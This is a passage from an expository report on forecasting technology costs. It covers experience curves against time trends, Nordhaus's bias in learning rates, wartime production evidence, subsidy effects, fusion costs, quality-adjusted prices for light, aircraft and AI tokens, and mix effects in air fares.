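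Production data helped with some products but not all. Production of titanium sponge, the raw form of titanium metal, grew very unevenly, and accounting for this cut the unexplained volatility of cost from 0.099 to 0.075. For hard disk drives, the experience curve fitted worse than the time trend, leaving a volatility of 0.364 rather than 0.314.

Lafond and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Alberth, in contrast to these results, found the experience curve vastly superior. Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. The 51-product test provides little evidence about which method to trust after a sharp change in production, because cumulative production grew smoothly for most of the products.

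The predicted error ranges were consistent with the actual errors once Lafond and colleagues allowed for shocks that carry over into the next year. They assumed that 19% of each shock recurs the following year, which was the average across products after they excluded nine extreme estimates. This raises the long-run variance by about 37%. Fitting the carry-over to the forecast errors suggested a value nearer 40%, which would raise the variance by 69%, but this estimate changed with the length of the history and the forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond's carry-over correction for the time trend raised the variance by about 90%. An experience-curve range can therefore be narrower than a time-trend range mainly because less carry-over was assumed, even when the production data add almost no information.

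The two forecasts for solar modules were nearly identical when Lafond and colleagues estimated the carry-over in the same way for both. Log cost fell by 0.1209 a year in the experience curve forecast and by 0.1213 in the time trend forecast, and the experience curve's range was only slightly narrower.

### Borrowing a learning rate

A technology that nobody has sold yet has no record of costs or production to fit, so forecasters use a learning rate from something else. Fusion power is a current example. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) builds on Woodruff's *A costing framework for fusion power plants* (2026), which sorts a fusion plant's costs into standard accounts so that engineers can compare designs. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, supported the extension.

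Woodruff and colleagues call learning models for fusion "poorly constrained", because no fleet of plants exists to supply data. They apply experience curves to the parts that factories could make repeatedly, such as magnets, laser modules and capacitor banks. Their model multiplies each part's baseline cost by three uncertain factors, for material prices, technical maturity and learning. For the learning factor, they fit a line to the logarithms of cost and production in an existing data set. They then use bootstrapping, which refits the line to many random resamples of the same points, and take the spread of the slopes as the uncertainty.

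The spread measures only the uncertainty in the slope fitted to the borrowed data. It leaves out the risk that fusion magnets will follow a different curve from the product that supplied the data, which is probably the larger uncertainty. Resampling individual points also treats them as independent. If costs follow a random walk, neighbouring points share most of their past shocks, and the spread will be too narrow even for the original product.

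The forecast cost of fusion power depends heavily on which learning rate is used. In *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected cost estimates from 56 sources and calculated the learning rates those estimates implied between the first fusion plant and the tenth. For magnetic fusion, which holds the hot fuel in place with magnets, the average estimated construction cost fell from $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant to $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars, and the mean learning rate was 19.5%. Historical learning rates for nuclear fission plants range from 2% to 15%, and some programmes had negative rates, meaning that later plants cost more. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so from the same starting cost, the tenth fusion plant would cost about $7,300 per kilowatt at a 15% learning rate and $11,800 at 2%.

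The 19.5% rate summarizes expectations, since nobody has built a first or tenth plant. Böhnlein and colleagues paired first-plant and tenth-plant estimates at random from different studies, so the rate mixes learning with differences between designs. Their first-plant figures also include two very expensive outliers, the experimental reactor ITER and a planned Chinese test reactor, which raise the implied rate. Böhnlein and colleagues also report rates of 30% for inertial fusion, which compresses small fuel pellets, and 20.7% for designs that combine magnets and compression. Both rates depend on assumed first-plant costs, set 30% and 50% above those of magnetic fusion.

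Lingxi Tang and co-authors at ETH Zurich surveyed experts to find a more realistic range. They concluded that fusion costs are likely to fall more slowly than earlier studies had assumed, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's news item *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*.

A forecaster who has the right learning rate still has to decide where to start counting cumulative production. Suppose that magnet makers have already produced, for other customers, the equivalent of nine fusion plants' worth of magnets. The first fusion plant brings the total to ten and the tenth brings it to 19, less than a doubling. With a learning rate of 20%, the tenth plant's magnets would cost 81% as much as the first plant's. If the count began with the first fusion plant, they would cost 48% as much.

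Learning also depends on how many plants companies build. Woodruff and colleagues recommend testing scenarios in which supply chains, permits and financing limit the pace. At the growth rate in Lafond and colleagues' data, solar modules went through five doublings in about 11 years. If companies finished one fusion plant every two years, five doublings, from the first plant to the thirty-second, would take 62 years.

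## Whether more production causes lower costs

A government that subsidizes solar panels to bring down their price assumes that panels bought today will make later ones cheaper than they would otherwise be. A good fit between cost and cumulative production is weak evidence for this, because falling costs can also increase sales and therefore production. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to how many panels have been made.

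### Nordhaus's argument

The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how far these other influences distort the curve. In the model, cost falls for two reasons. Learning lowers it as cumulative production grows, with a true experience exponent b. Everything else lowers it at a constant yearly rate h, which covers research, economies of scale, new inventions and ideas from other industries. If output and cumulative output both grow at rate g, cost falls at rate p:

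p = h + bg

Output growth in turn depends on cost. Prices follow costs, and buyers respond with a demand elasticity ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales also grow at a rate z for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes and population:

g = εp + z

Solving the two equations together gives the rates that an observer would see:

p = (h + bz)/(1 − εb)

g = (εh + z)/(1 − εb)

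Someone who fits an experience curve to this history measures the ratio of the two, β = p/g:

β = (h + bz)/(εh + z)

The fitted slope β equals the true b if h is zero. Otherwise it misses by

β − b = h(1 − εb)/(εh + z)

When h is positive, the slope is too high as long as εb is below 1. The text of Nordhaus's working paper reverses this inequality, but its formula and examples agree with the version given here. If εb reached 1, each fall in cost would raise sales enough to cause another fall at least as large, and the model would have no steady growth rate. So whenever the model has a steady growth rate, other sources of improvement make learning look stronger than it is. If h is negative, for instance because materials are getting more expensive, learning looks weaker than it is.

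Nordhaus gives two numerical cases for a typical industry with an elasticity of 1, demand growth of 4% a year apart from the effect of price, and improvement of 1% a year from causes other than production. In the first case, the true b is zero, so producing more does not lower the product's cost, yet the fitted slope is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, an apparent learning rate of 13%. In the second, the true b is 0.25, a learning rate of 16%, but the fitted slope is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, an apparent learning rate of 24%.

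When demand grows only because the price falls (z = 0), the formula reduces to β = 1/ε, so the estimated slope depends only on how buyers respond to prices. An elasticity of 2 would then produce a slope of 0.5, which a forecaster would read as a learning rate of 29%, whatever the true b was.

### Good forecasts from a biased slope

When the true b is 0.25, output grows by 6.7% a year and cost falls by 2.7%. The fitted curve also gives a 2.7% fall (0.4 × 6.7%), so its forecasts are right for as long as output keeps growing at that rate. Because of Sahal's equivalence between steady time trends and experience curves, the same history fits many combinations of b and h, and their forecasts differ only if output growth changes.

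| b | h | Yearly fall in cost if production stops | If cumulative output grows 6.7% a year | If it grows 13.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 (true) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 (fitted) | 0 | 0 | 2.7% | 5.3% |

Suppose a subsidy doubles the growth rates of output and cumulative output. The fitted curve predicts that cost will fall by 5.3% a year, but cost actually falls by 4.3%. After 20 years, cost is 42% of today's level instead of the predicted 34%.

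An error of one percentage point a year matters more in an estimate of what the subsidy achieved than in a forecast of cost. The fitted curve implies that the subsidy makes cost fall by an extra 2.7 points a year. The true figure is 1.7, so the curve overstates the benefit by about 60%. Had there been no learning at all, the subsidy would have bought a great deal of the product without making it any cheaper. In a slump, the curve underestimates the fall in cost because it leaves out the improvement that would continue without new production.

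### Nordhaus's tests on US industries

The obvious remedy is to put both cumulative production and a time trend into one regression. When production grows steadily, however, the two rise almost in step, and the regression has little to tell them apart by. (Forecasts from the combined formula have also done poorly in hindcasts.)

Nordhaus regressed productivity in the whole US nonfarm business sector from 1948 to 2007 on time and cumulative output, separately and together. Time alone gave an improvement of about 1% a year. Cumulative output alone gave a slope of 0.28, which is a believable learning rate of 18%. With both in the regression, the slope on cumulative output jumped to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. That rate fits the record only if all other factors combined reduced productivity by roughly 7% a year.

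A second test covered 34 industries, from farms and trucking to computers and film. To measure each industry's cost decline, Nordhaus compared its prices with average hourly earnings. With no time trend in the regression, only four of the 34 slopes fell between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible. The median was 1.16 and the largest was 10.1. Adding a time trend produced slopes that were almost uncorrelated with the first set, with a correlation of 0.009.

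This is a harsher test than most technology forecasts face, because the industries are broad and many are mature. When output grows slowly, even a small outside improvement makes up much of the slope. Production of solar modules grew far faster. If one percentage point of the 12.1% yearly fall in their cost came from outside the industry, the 23% learning rate that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated would drop only to 21.5%. An outside contribution of five points a year would lower it to 14%. Determining whether solar had such help requires evidence from the history of solar manufacturing, since it can't be inferred from the slope.

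### American war production as an experiment

To measure b properly, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost, and unevenly enough to be distinguished from a steady trend over time. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found both conditions in US arms production during the Second World War. They treated it as a natural experiment, an event that varies one cause much as a researcher would in a planned experiment.

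US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The needs of the battlefield determined most of the orders, and an Army review board noted in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In Nordhaus's terms, ε was close to zero, so cheaper weapons did not cause much of the rise in production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could therefore estimate the cost equation directly, by adding a constant to the experience curve in changes:

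change in log cost = −h − b × change in log cumulative production + shock

Wartime orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production drastically by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling even as monthly output shrank. Across the data, the current rate of production made almost no difference to cost once the regression included experience and time. This weakens a rival explanation that costs fell only because factories were running at a larger scale.

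Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, obtained by matching production records to a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains price indexes for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

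| Data | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.253 | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.098 | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

In the version published in 2022, they conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". The result partly supports each side of the dispute. Experience still lowered costs after they allowed for time, but leaving out the time trend inflated the slope of the experience curve by nearly 80% for unit costs and contract prices, the kind of bias Nordhaus described.

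The estimates were also steadier than Nordhaus's. Of the labour series, 118 were long enough to analyse individually, and adding a time trend to the regression changed the slope little for most of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute the difference to uneven wartime production, since output in many of Nordhaus's industries probably grew too smoothly for the method to work.

### How much the wartime result can support

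The strongest wartime evidence concerns labour hours, which fell by an average of 6.6% a month, compared with 0.8% for unit costs and contract prices. Hours also fell much faster than costs for the B-17. One reason for the difference is that the labour data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Another may be that factories bought machines to replace workers, which reduces the hours per unit by more than it reduces the total cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Thompson's 2001 study of Liberty ships (mass-produced wartime freighters), which found that extra capital explained most of a labour productivity gain that earlier researchers had attributed to learning.

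The contract-price result is fragile. It leaves out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods at rising prices. With the remaining seven series, the slope is 0.106, just short of conventional statistical significance. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each series its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the new estimate was too uncertain to rule out their original one.

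The split between experience and time also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated that prior experience equaled about a fifth of wartime production, because the country had built around 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other assumptions often attributed more of the fall in costs to time, but only implausible ones raised its share above about 70%. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2021), it is also unclear whether the handbook's costs already allow for wartime inflation, which ran at about 6% a year after 1942. If they do not, real costs fell faster than the data show, and most of the extra fall would be attributed to the time trend. Adding a producer price index to the regressions did not change the main results.

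Even an exact split between experience and time would not identify the causes within each part. Cumulative production may reflect workers' practice, research that grew along with orders, or both. The time trend includes improvements that would have come without the war, but it may also include new factories and government research that the war brought about. A large subsidy programme might bring about similar investment, in which case the experience share would understate the effect of demand. If research instead lowered costs while production happened to be rising, b is too high. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research data for individual products, so they could not determine which of these explanations was right.

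Wartime manufacturers also made large numbers of weapons to nearly fixed designs, whereas a maker of batteries or wind turbines changes its product every few years. The gains on individual weapons did not make manufacturing as a whole more productive. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that the sector's total factor productivity (its output per unit of labour and capital combined) fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. A car plant that switches to bombers may get better at making them every month and still be less productive than it was at making cars, and a government that tracks only the falling cost of the bombers will miss that loss of productivity.

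### Subsidizing production to lower costs

Learning justifies a subsidy only if it also benefits competitors and future buyers, because a company that will keep the benefits of its own experience already has a reason to sell cheaply at first and recover the money later. Gillingham and Stock (2018) make this argument for solar panels and electric vehicles, whose early subsidies look expensive if one counts only the pollution they avoid immediately.

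There is some evidence that one firm's production can also lower other firms' costs. Bradt, who modelled the market for solar installation in California, estimates that a 1% increase in an installer's cumulative production lowers its installation-specific costs by 0.7%, and that other installers benefit from the learning too. In the model, a state subsidy for buyers raised adoption by 4%, but subsidies that helped new installers enter the market did more for overall welfare. Even where learning occurs, subsidizing purchases may not be the best way to encourage it.

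The size of a justified subsidy depends directly on b. In a later summary of the argument, Nordhaus (2011) calculates how much one extra unit today saves on all future units, as a fraction of today's cost. If r is the yearly discount rate, the fraction works out as

learning discount = bg/(r + p)

With b at 0.3, output growth of 10%, a discount rate of 5% and no outside improvement, p is 3% and the discount is 0.03/0.08, or about 37%. In an idealized market where producers ignore these future savings, that would be the efficient subsidy. (The 2009 paper had implied a subsidy of more than 50% for the same inputs.)

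Nordhaus then supposes that the true b is 0.1, that a biased regression gives 0.3, and that the discount rate is 3%. The fitted value implies a subsidy of 50%, twice the 25% implied by the true value. That comparison assumes that cost falls by only 1% a year when b is 0.1. If the regression gave 0.3 because cost really was falling by 3% a year, with two percentage points of that fall due to causes other than production, the right subsidy is 0.01/0.06, or 17%, and the fitted subsidy is three times as large as it should be.

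The wartime split suggests roughly how much a published learning rate might need to be corrected. If experience caused half of the past decline in the cost of solar modules, b would be 0.19 instead of 0.38, and doubling world cumulative production would cut the cost by 12% instead of 23%. A national programme that added 5% to the world total would cut the cost by 0.9% instead of 1.8%. Both savings are small, but they apply to modules bought worldwide, and they shrink only as the programme's contribution becomes a smaller share of the total.

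There is no strong reason to expect solar power to have the same split as wartime aircraft, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer stress that the effect of experience varied greatly between products. They advise governments to check whether a product's costs have fallen with experience before subsidizing it. For a product with steady growth, this check has the same problem Nordhaus identified, because costs would have fallen with experience even if experience had no effect. It would be more useful to examine years when production surged or collapsed for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a sudden change in a subsidy, and to examine parts of the product separately. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out in a study of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen) that different components may get cheaper through different mechanisms.

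The assumed cause of falling costs affects national climate plans as well as individual subsidies. Coppens et al. (2024) surveyed the main climate-economy models used to inform policy. The most common assumptions about how clean technology improves were learning by doing and a fixed trend over time, and changing the assumption changed the recommended policy considerably. Strong learning is a reason to build early to bring costs down, while a time trend gives governments more reason to wait for cheaper equipment.

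How much this matters for a particular subsidy depends on what else the subsidy achieves. In *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change*, Hahn, Hendren and colleagues (2024) estimated the benefits to society per dollar of net government spending on past US policies, with and without learning. They valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $193 in 2020 and, in the version with learning, assumed the published experience curves were causal.

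| Subsidy | Benefit per dollar without learning | Benefit per dollar with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (production tax credits) | $3.85 | $5.87 |
| Residential solar | $1.45 | $3.86 |
| Electric vehicles | about $1 | about $1.40 |

On these figures, wind credits are a good use of public money even if more production does not lower costs at all, because they displace so much pollution. Residential solar subsidies also return more than they cost without counting learning, but most of their apparent advantage over other subsidies comes from learning. Electric vehicle subsidies roughly break even without it, so the case for them depends on how much of the fall in battery costs came from making more batteries.

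## The choice of unit, changes in quality, and prices that are not costs

An improvement rate depends on what the forecaster counts as one unit and on whether the records contain production costs or the prices buyers paid. Most long records contain only prices.

### Light instead of lamps

People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity because they want light. Economists measure light in lumen-hours, where a lumen is a measure of visible light and an old 60-watt bulb gives out about 800 of them. As Our World in Data's *Light at Night* explains, working out the price of light takes the price of the fuel, the price of the lamp, and the amount of light the lamp gets from the fuel:

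price of a lumen-hour = (fuel price ÷ lumen-hours per unit of fuel) + (lamp price ÷ lumen-hours over the lamp's life)

An ordinary price index for fuel and lamps misses most of the improvement in efficiency because it compares each product's price only with that product's earlier price. Suppose a dollar's worth of candles gives 100 lumen-hours of light and a dollar's worth of gas gives 200. If households switch from candles to gas and neither price changes, the index stays flat, although light now costs half as much. After ten such switches, the index would still be flat, but light would cost 1/1,024 of what it did originally.

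The real error was about that large. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus compared the price of light with traditional price indexes and found that the indexes had overstated the growth in lighting prices by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 1800s. Over about 190 years, that is an error of almost 4% a year. Most of the progress the indexes missed was in efficiency. An open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt, according to an estimate by Nordhaus reported in HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*, while an old incandescent bulb gives about 14.

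In the United Kingdom, the price of light fell faster than the price of lighting fuel. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, between 1300 and 2000 the price of fuel fell tenfold, lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient, and the price of light fell nearly 12,000-fold. These declines average 0.3% a year for fuel and 1.3% a year for light. The decline in the price of light was faster after 1800. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) puts the price in 2000 at less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level, a fall of about 4% a year.

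Even a lumen-hour is not perfectly constant in quality. Electric light does not smoke or drip, and it comes on at a switch. Similarly, faster ships and containers have made a delivered ton more useful. A fixed physical unit leaves out such gains, so the measured rate of improvement is probably too low.

### Valuing aircraft by what they earn

Aircraft are harder to compare than lamps because a new model may be larger, faster and cheaper to run all at once. One solution is to value an aircraft by the net revenue it can earn, meaning its fares minus its operating costs, as the economist Robert Gordon did in *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices* (1990).

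An invented pair of planes shows how this works, with fares and fuel prices held constant.

| | Old plane | New plane |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $10 million | $15 million |
| Yearly fares | $10 million | $20 million |
| Yearly fuel | $3 million | $5 million |
| Yearly crew, maintenance and other running costs | $5 million | $9 million |
| Yearly net revenue | $2 million | $6 million |
| Purchase price per dollar of yearly net revenue | $5.00 | $2.50 |

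The purchase price rose by 50%. Since fares are constant, the new plane carries twice as much, so its price per unit of carrying capacity fell by 25%. Its price per unit of net revenue fell by 50%. All three figures are correct, and a forecaster has to choose the one that answers the question.

The net revenue method also requires a judgement about which fuel prices to use, and this changes the result even when the planes and their purchase prices stay the same. If fuel is 20% more expensive than in the table, the old plane earns $1.4 million a year and the new one $5 million, and the adjusted price falls by 58%. If fuel is 20% cheaper, the adjusted price falls by 44%.

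The adjusted price of aircraft also differs from the cost of flying. In this example, if owning a plane costs a tenth of its purchase price each year, the total cost of carrying a given number of passengers falls by only 14%. The adjusted price falls much faster because modest savings can double net revenue, which is a small difference between two large sums. Applying the adjusted rate to the purchase price and then forecasting fuel and crew savings separately would count those savings twice.

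### Estimating the value of quality from prices

When nobody can calculate what an improvement earns, economists often infer its value from what buyers pay. A hedonic index does this with a regression that relates the price of each model on sale to its characteristics, such as a computer's speed and memory:

log price = that period's price level + β × quality

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a better model at any one time. The change in log price at constant quality is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average quality. If one unit of quality adds 20% to the price, and average quality rises by one unit while the average price stays the same, the hedonic index falls by about 17%.

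A hedonic index adjusts prices for a product's characteristics, so its result depends on which characteristics the economist includes and on whether market prices reflect what those characteristics are worth to buyers. *Product Innovations, Price Indices, and the Mismeasurement of Economic Performance* used a model of buyers' choices to measure the quality-adjusted price of CT scanners, which take cross-sectional X-ray images. It found that the price fell by an average of 55% a year in the technology's first decade. A hedonic index captured only a small fraction of that fall, and an index with no quality adjustment rose substantially.

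### The price of AI

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about 75% a year. But a token from the later model is worth more, and models use very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question.

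A common alternative is to fix a level of performance and find the cheapest model that reaches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates from the research group Epoch AI on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures that pace from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests it goes back to 2021.

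Their most striking example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a hedonic index that included a measure of each model's capability, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. The table shows the results alongside those of Roodman and Bye.

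| What the rate follows | Source | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Average list price per token of the models on sale | Zhu | 7% rise |
| Each model's own list price per token | Zhu | 7% fall |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 40% fall |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score, average of five tests | Roodman and Bye | 92% fall |
| Cheapest way to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond | Roodman and Bye | 99% fall |

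Zhu's three rates all cover January 2025 to July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, but they kept releasing better models at similar prices. An index that follows each model separately therefore misses most of the improvement, as the fuel and lamp indexes did. In logarithms, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year and the gain in capability was worth 0.58, so the price adjusted for capability fell by 0.51, or 40%.

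The estimated 40% yearly fall has a statistical 95% range of 10% to 59%, and Zhu's other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave central estimates of up to 59%. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but with one method it reduced the estimated yearly fall from 53% to 30%. A hedonic index depends on the gaps between models' scores as well as their ranking, so researchers who agree on the ranking can still get very different rates.

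Zhu's rate is also lower than Roodman and Bye's partly because it covers the whole market instead of the cheapest way to reach a score. In Zhu's data, though, even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Roodman and Bye also count the cost of answering a whole question, so their rate reflects changes in the number of tokens a model needs. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but had too little data to establish a decline or to test the one Epoch AI reported.

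### Why the threshold matters

The rate of decline for a fixed score depends on the test. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate can differ even between two mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.23-fold on the other.

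The rate of decline also depends on how long ago models first reached the score. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. The GPQA example covers only the first, fastest period. Extending its rate of 80-fold a year for two more years would predict a further 6,400-fold fall, while 4.7-fold a year would predict a 22-fold fall.

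A company that asked 10,000 such questions a month would have paid $3,000 a month at the start of 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about $4 a month. Its bill would fall that far only if it kept asking the same kind of question and accepted the same quality of answer. Many users instead move to the newest model, whose price per token may be no lower, or use it for harder tasks. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes another reason bills can rise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks when the user spends more on each run.

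Something similar happened with light. Fouquet and Pearson found that the average Briton used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800. The price had fallen to about a three-thousandth of its 1800 level, so spending on light per person would have roughly doubled.

### When a price falls faster than the cost

What a buyer pays is the production cost plus the seller's profit and any taxes, minus any subsidies. Financing belongs to the production cost, though it too can change without any change in the technology. A price record combines all of these. Without taxes or subsidies, the fall in price splits exactly in two:

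fall in log price = fall in log cost + fall in log (price ÷ cost)

Suppose a new product costs 50 cents to make and its only seller charges $1.00. Production cost falls by 2% a year. Competitors arrive, and after ten years the price is 45 cents.

| Year | Production cost | Profit per unit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 cents | 50.0 cents | 100.0 cents |
| 5 | 45.2 cents | 21.9 cents | 67.1 cents |
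| 10 | 40.9 cents | 4.1 cents | 45.0 cents |
| 20 (both trends extended) | 33.4 cents | −13.1 cents | 20.3 cents |

The price has fallen by 7.7% a year, nearly four times as fast as the cost, and its path on a logarithmic chart is a perfectly straight line. About three-quarters of the fall in log price came from shrinking profit. If the price and cost kept falling at these rates, the price would drop below the production cost in less than two years.

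A shrinking margin can speed up the fall in price only while there is profit left to give up. In this example, lowering the price from twice the cost to the cost itself halves it once, however many years that takes. After that, the price can fall only as fast as the cost does, unless someone pays for the losses. Improvements in production methods have no comparable fixed limit, although they may slow for other reasons.

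Early prices below cost have the opposite effect. If a company sells a product for 60 cents when it costs $1.00 to make, and ten years later sells it for 55 cents when it costs 50 cents to make, the price has fallen by 0.9% a year. The cost has fallen by 6.7% a year. A forecaster who had only the prices would conclude that the technology had barely improved.

Subsidies and taxes can change the measured rate of improvement without any change in production. If a government introduces a 30% subsidy during a ten-year record, a product whose full price stays at $100 ends up costing buyers $70. That looks like progress of 3.5% a year, but the price buyers pay would rise by 43% if the subsidy ended. A tax cut has a similar one-time effect. If a shortage doubled the price in the first year of the record, the return to normal over the next ten years also adds about 7% a year to the apparent improvement.

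### How much of AI's price decline is profit

AI prices present the same problem. Du points out that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 launched in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, because no company could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. The price gap is good evidence that the technology did not require a price as high as o1's. It does not show how much of the $15 was profit, since DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design or accepted a loss, and Du has no figures for either company's production costs.

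Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, and attributes the change to competition. The evidence for that exact date is weaker than the reported significance level of 0.005 suggests, because Du chose the date that gave the strongest result. Du separately calculates that productivity rose about fourfold during 2024, almost entirely through better technology. But this calculation measures input by price, so it would count price cuts from a price war as better technology.

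In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that investors have paid for large losses at AI companies, and he expects the decline in prices to look much flatter with those losses added back. Adding them back would flatten the decline only if losses had grown relative to prices. If a company always charges 80% of its costs, for example, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs.

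*The Price of Progress* tries to remove the effect of changing profits by looking at open models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition among these sellers should keep prices close to the cost of running the models. The price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. When the study restricted the data to open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the decline due to more efficient software was only about 3-fold a year. Some of the gap between the two figures comes from cheaper hardware, which is also progress, rather than from changes in profit.

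A forecaster who can estimate production cost should extend the cost trend and then add a plausible profit. In the invented example, if cost falls by 2% a year and the profit margin stays at its year-10 level, the price in year 20 is about 37 cents. Extending the price trend instead gives 20 cents, which is less than the product would cost to make.

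## Air fares: route mix, regulation and fuel

US airlines' records of revenue and traffic go back to the mid-twentieth century, so forecasters can measure fares over many decades. The usual measure is yield, which is passenger revenue divided by passenger-miles (one passenger flying one mile). Yield is a price, so it includes the airline's profit or loss. It is also an average over flights of very different lengths, so it can fall for decades while every fare stays the same.

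### The mix effect

Suppose that short flights cost 20 cents a mile and long flights 10 cents, after inflation, and that neither price changes for 20 years. Short flights make up 80% of passenger-miles at the start and 40% at the end. Yield falls from 18 cents (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) to 14 cents (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10), or by 1.25% a year, although no trip has become cheaper.

This is a mix effect, a change in an average that comes only from shifting shares. It can occur in any average over unlike things, including freight rates when cargo travels further. To separate it from real changes in fares, a forecaster can split the change in yield into two sums over all routes:

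change in yield = Σ (share × change in fare) + Σ (fare × change in share)

The first sum uses fixed shares and the second uses fixed fares. The split is exact if the fixed values are halfway between each route's starting and final values. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 20 × (−0.4) + 10 × 0.4, or −4 cents.

If both fares had also fallen by 1% a year, yield would have fallen by 2.2% a year, to 11.5 cents. By the formula, 2.9 cents of that fall comes from cheaper fares and 3.6 cents from the shift towards long flights. Anyone who took 2.2% as the rate of progress would be using more than twice the true rate of 1%.

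A mix effect stops when the mix can shift no further. The table extends the original example, in which each fare stays constant, on the assumption that the short-haul share keeps falling by two percentage points a year until it reaches zero.

| Year | Short-haul share | Actual yield | Trend of 1.25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18.0 cents | 18.0 cents |
| 20 | 40% | 14.0 cents | 14.0 cents |
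| 40 | 0% | 10.0 cents | 10.9 cents |
| 60 | 0% | 10.0 cents | 8.5 cents |

The forecast does well for the first 20 years, and even looks conservative. In year 47 it falls below 10 cents, which is impossible because no flight costs less than that. A hindcast from year 20 to year 40 would not have revealed this problem.

### Why long flights cost less per mile

Part of the cost of a flight does not depend on its length. The airline has to sell the ticket, load the bags, pay the airport and burn extra fuel in the climb whether the plane goes 200 miles or 2,000. If these fixed costs come to F per passenger and each mile adds v, the cost per mile is v + F/distance. If F is $50 and v is 8 cents, a 250-mile flight costs 28 cents a mile, a 500-mile flight 18 cents, a 1,000-mile flight 13 cents and a 2,000-mile flight 10.5 cents.

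Real fares can vary as much. *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?* (Richards 2007) gives fares from the second quarter of 2006 for routes on which American Airlines was the largest carrier. They averaged $119 on routes of up to 250 miles, or at least 47 cents a mile, and $326 on routes of more than 2,000 miles, or at most 16 cents a mile.

A forecaster can remove the effect of flight length by calculating the average fare in each distance band and weighting the bands by their shares in one chosen year. In the invented example, this weighted average correctly shows no change.

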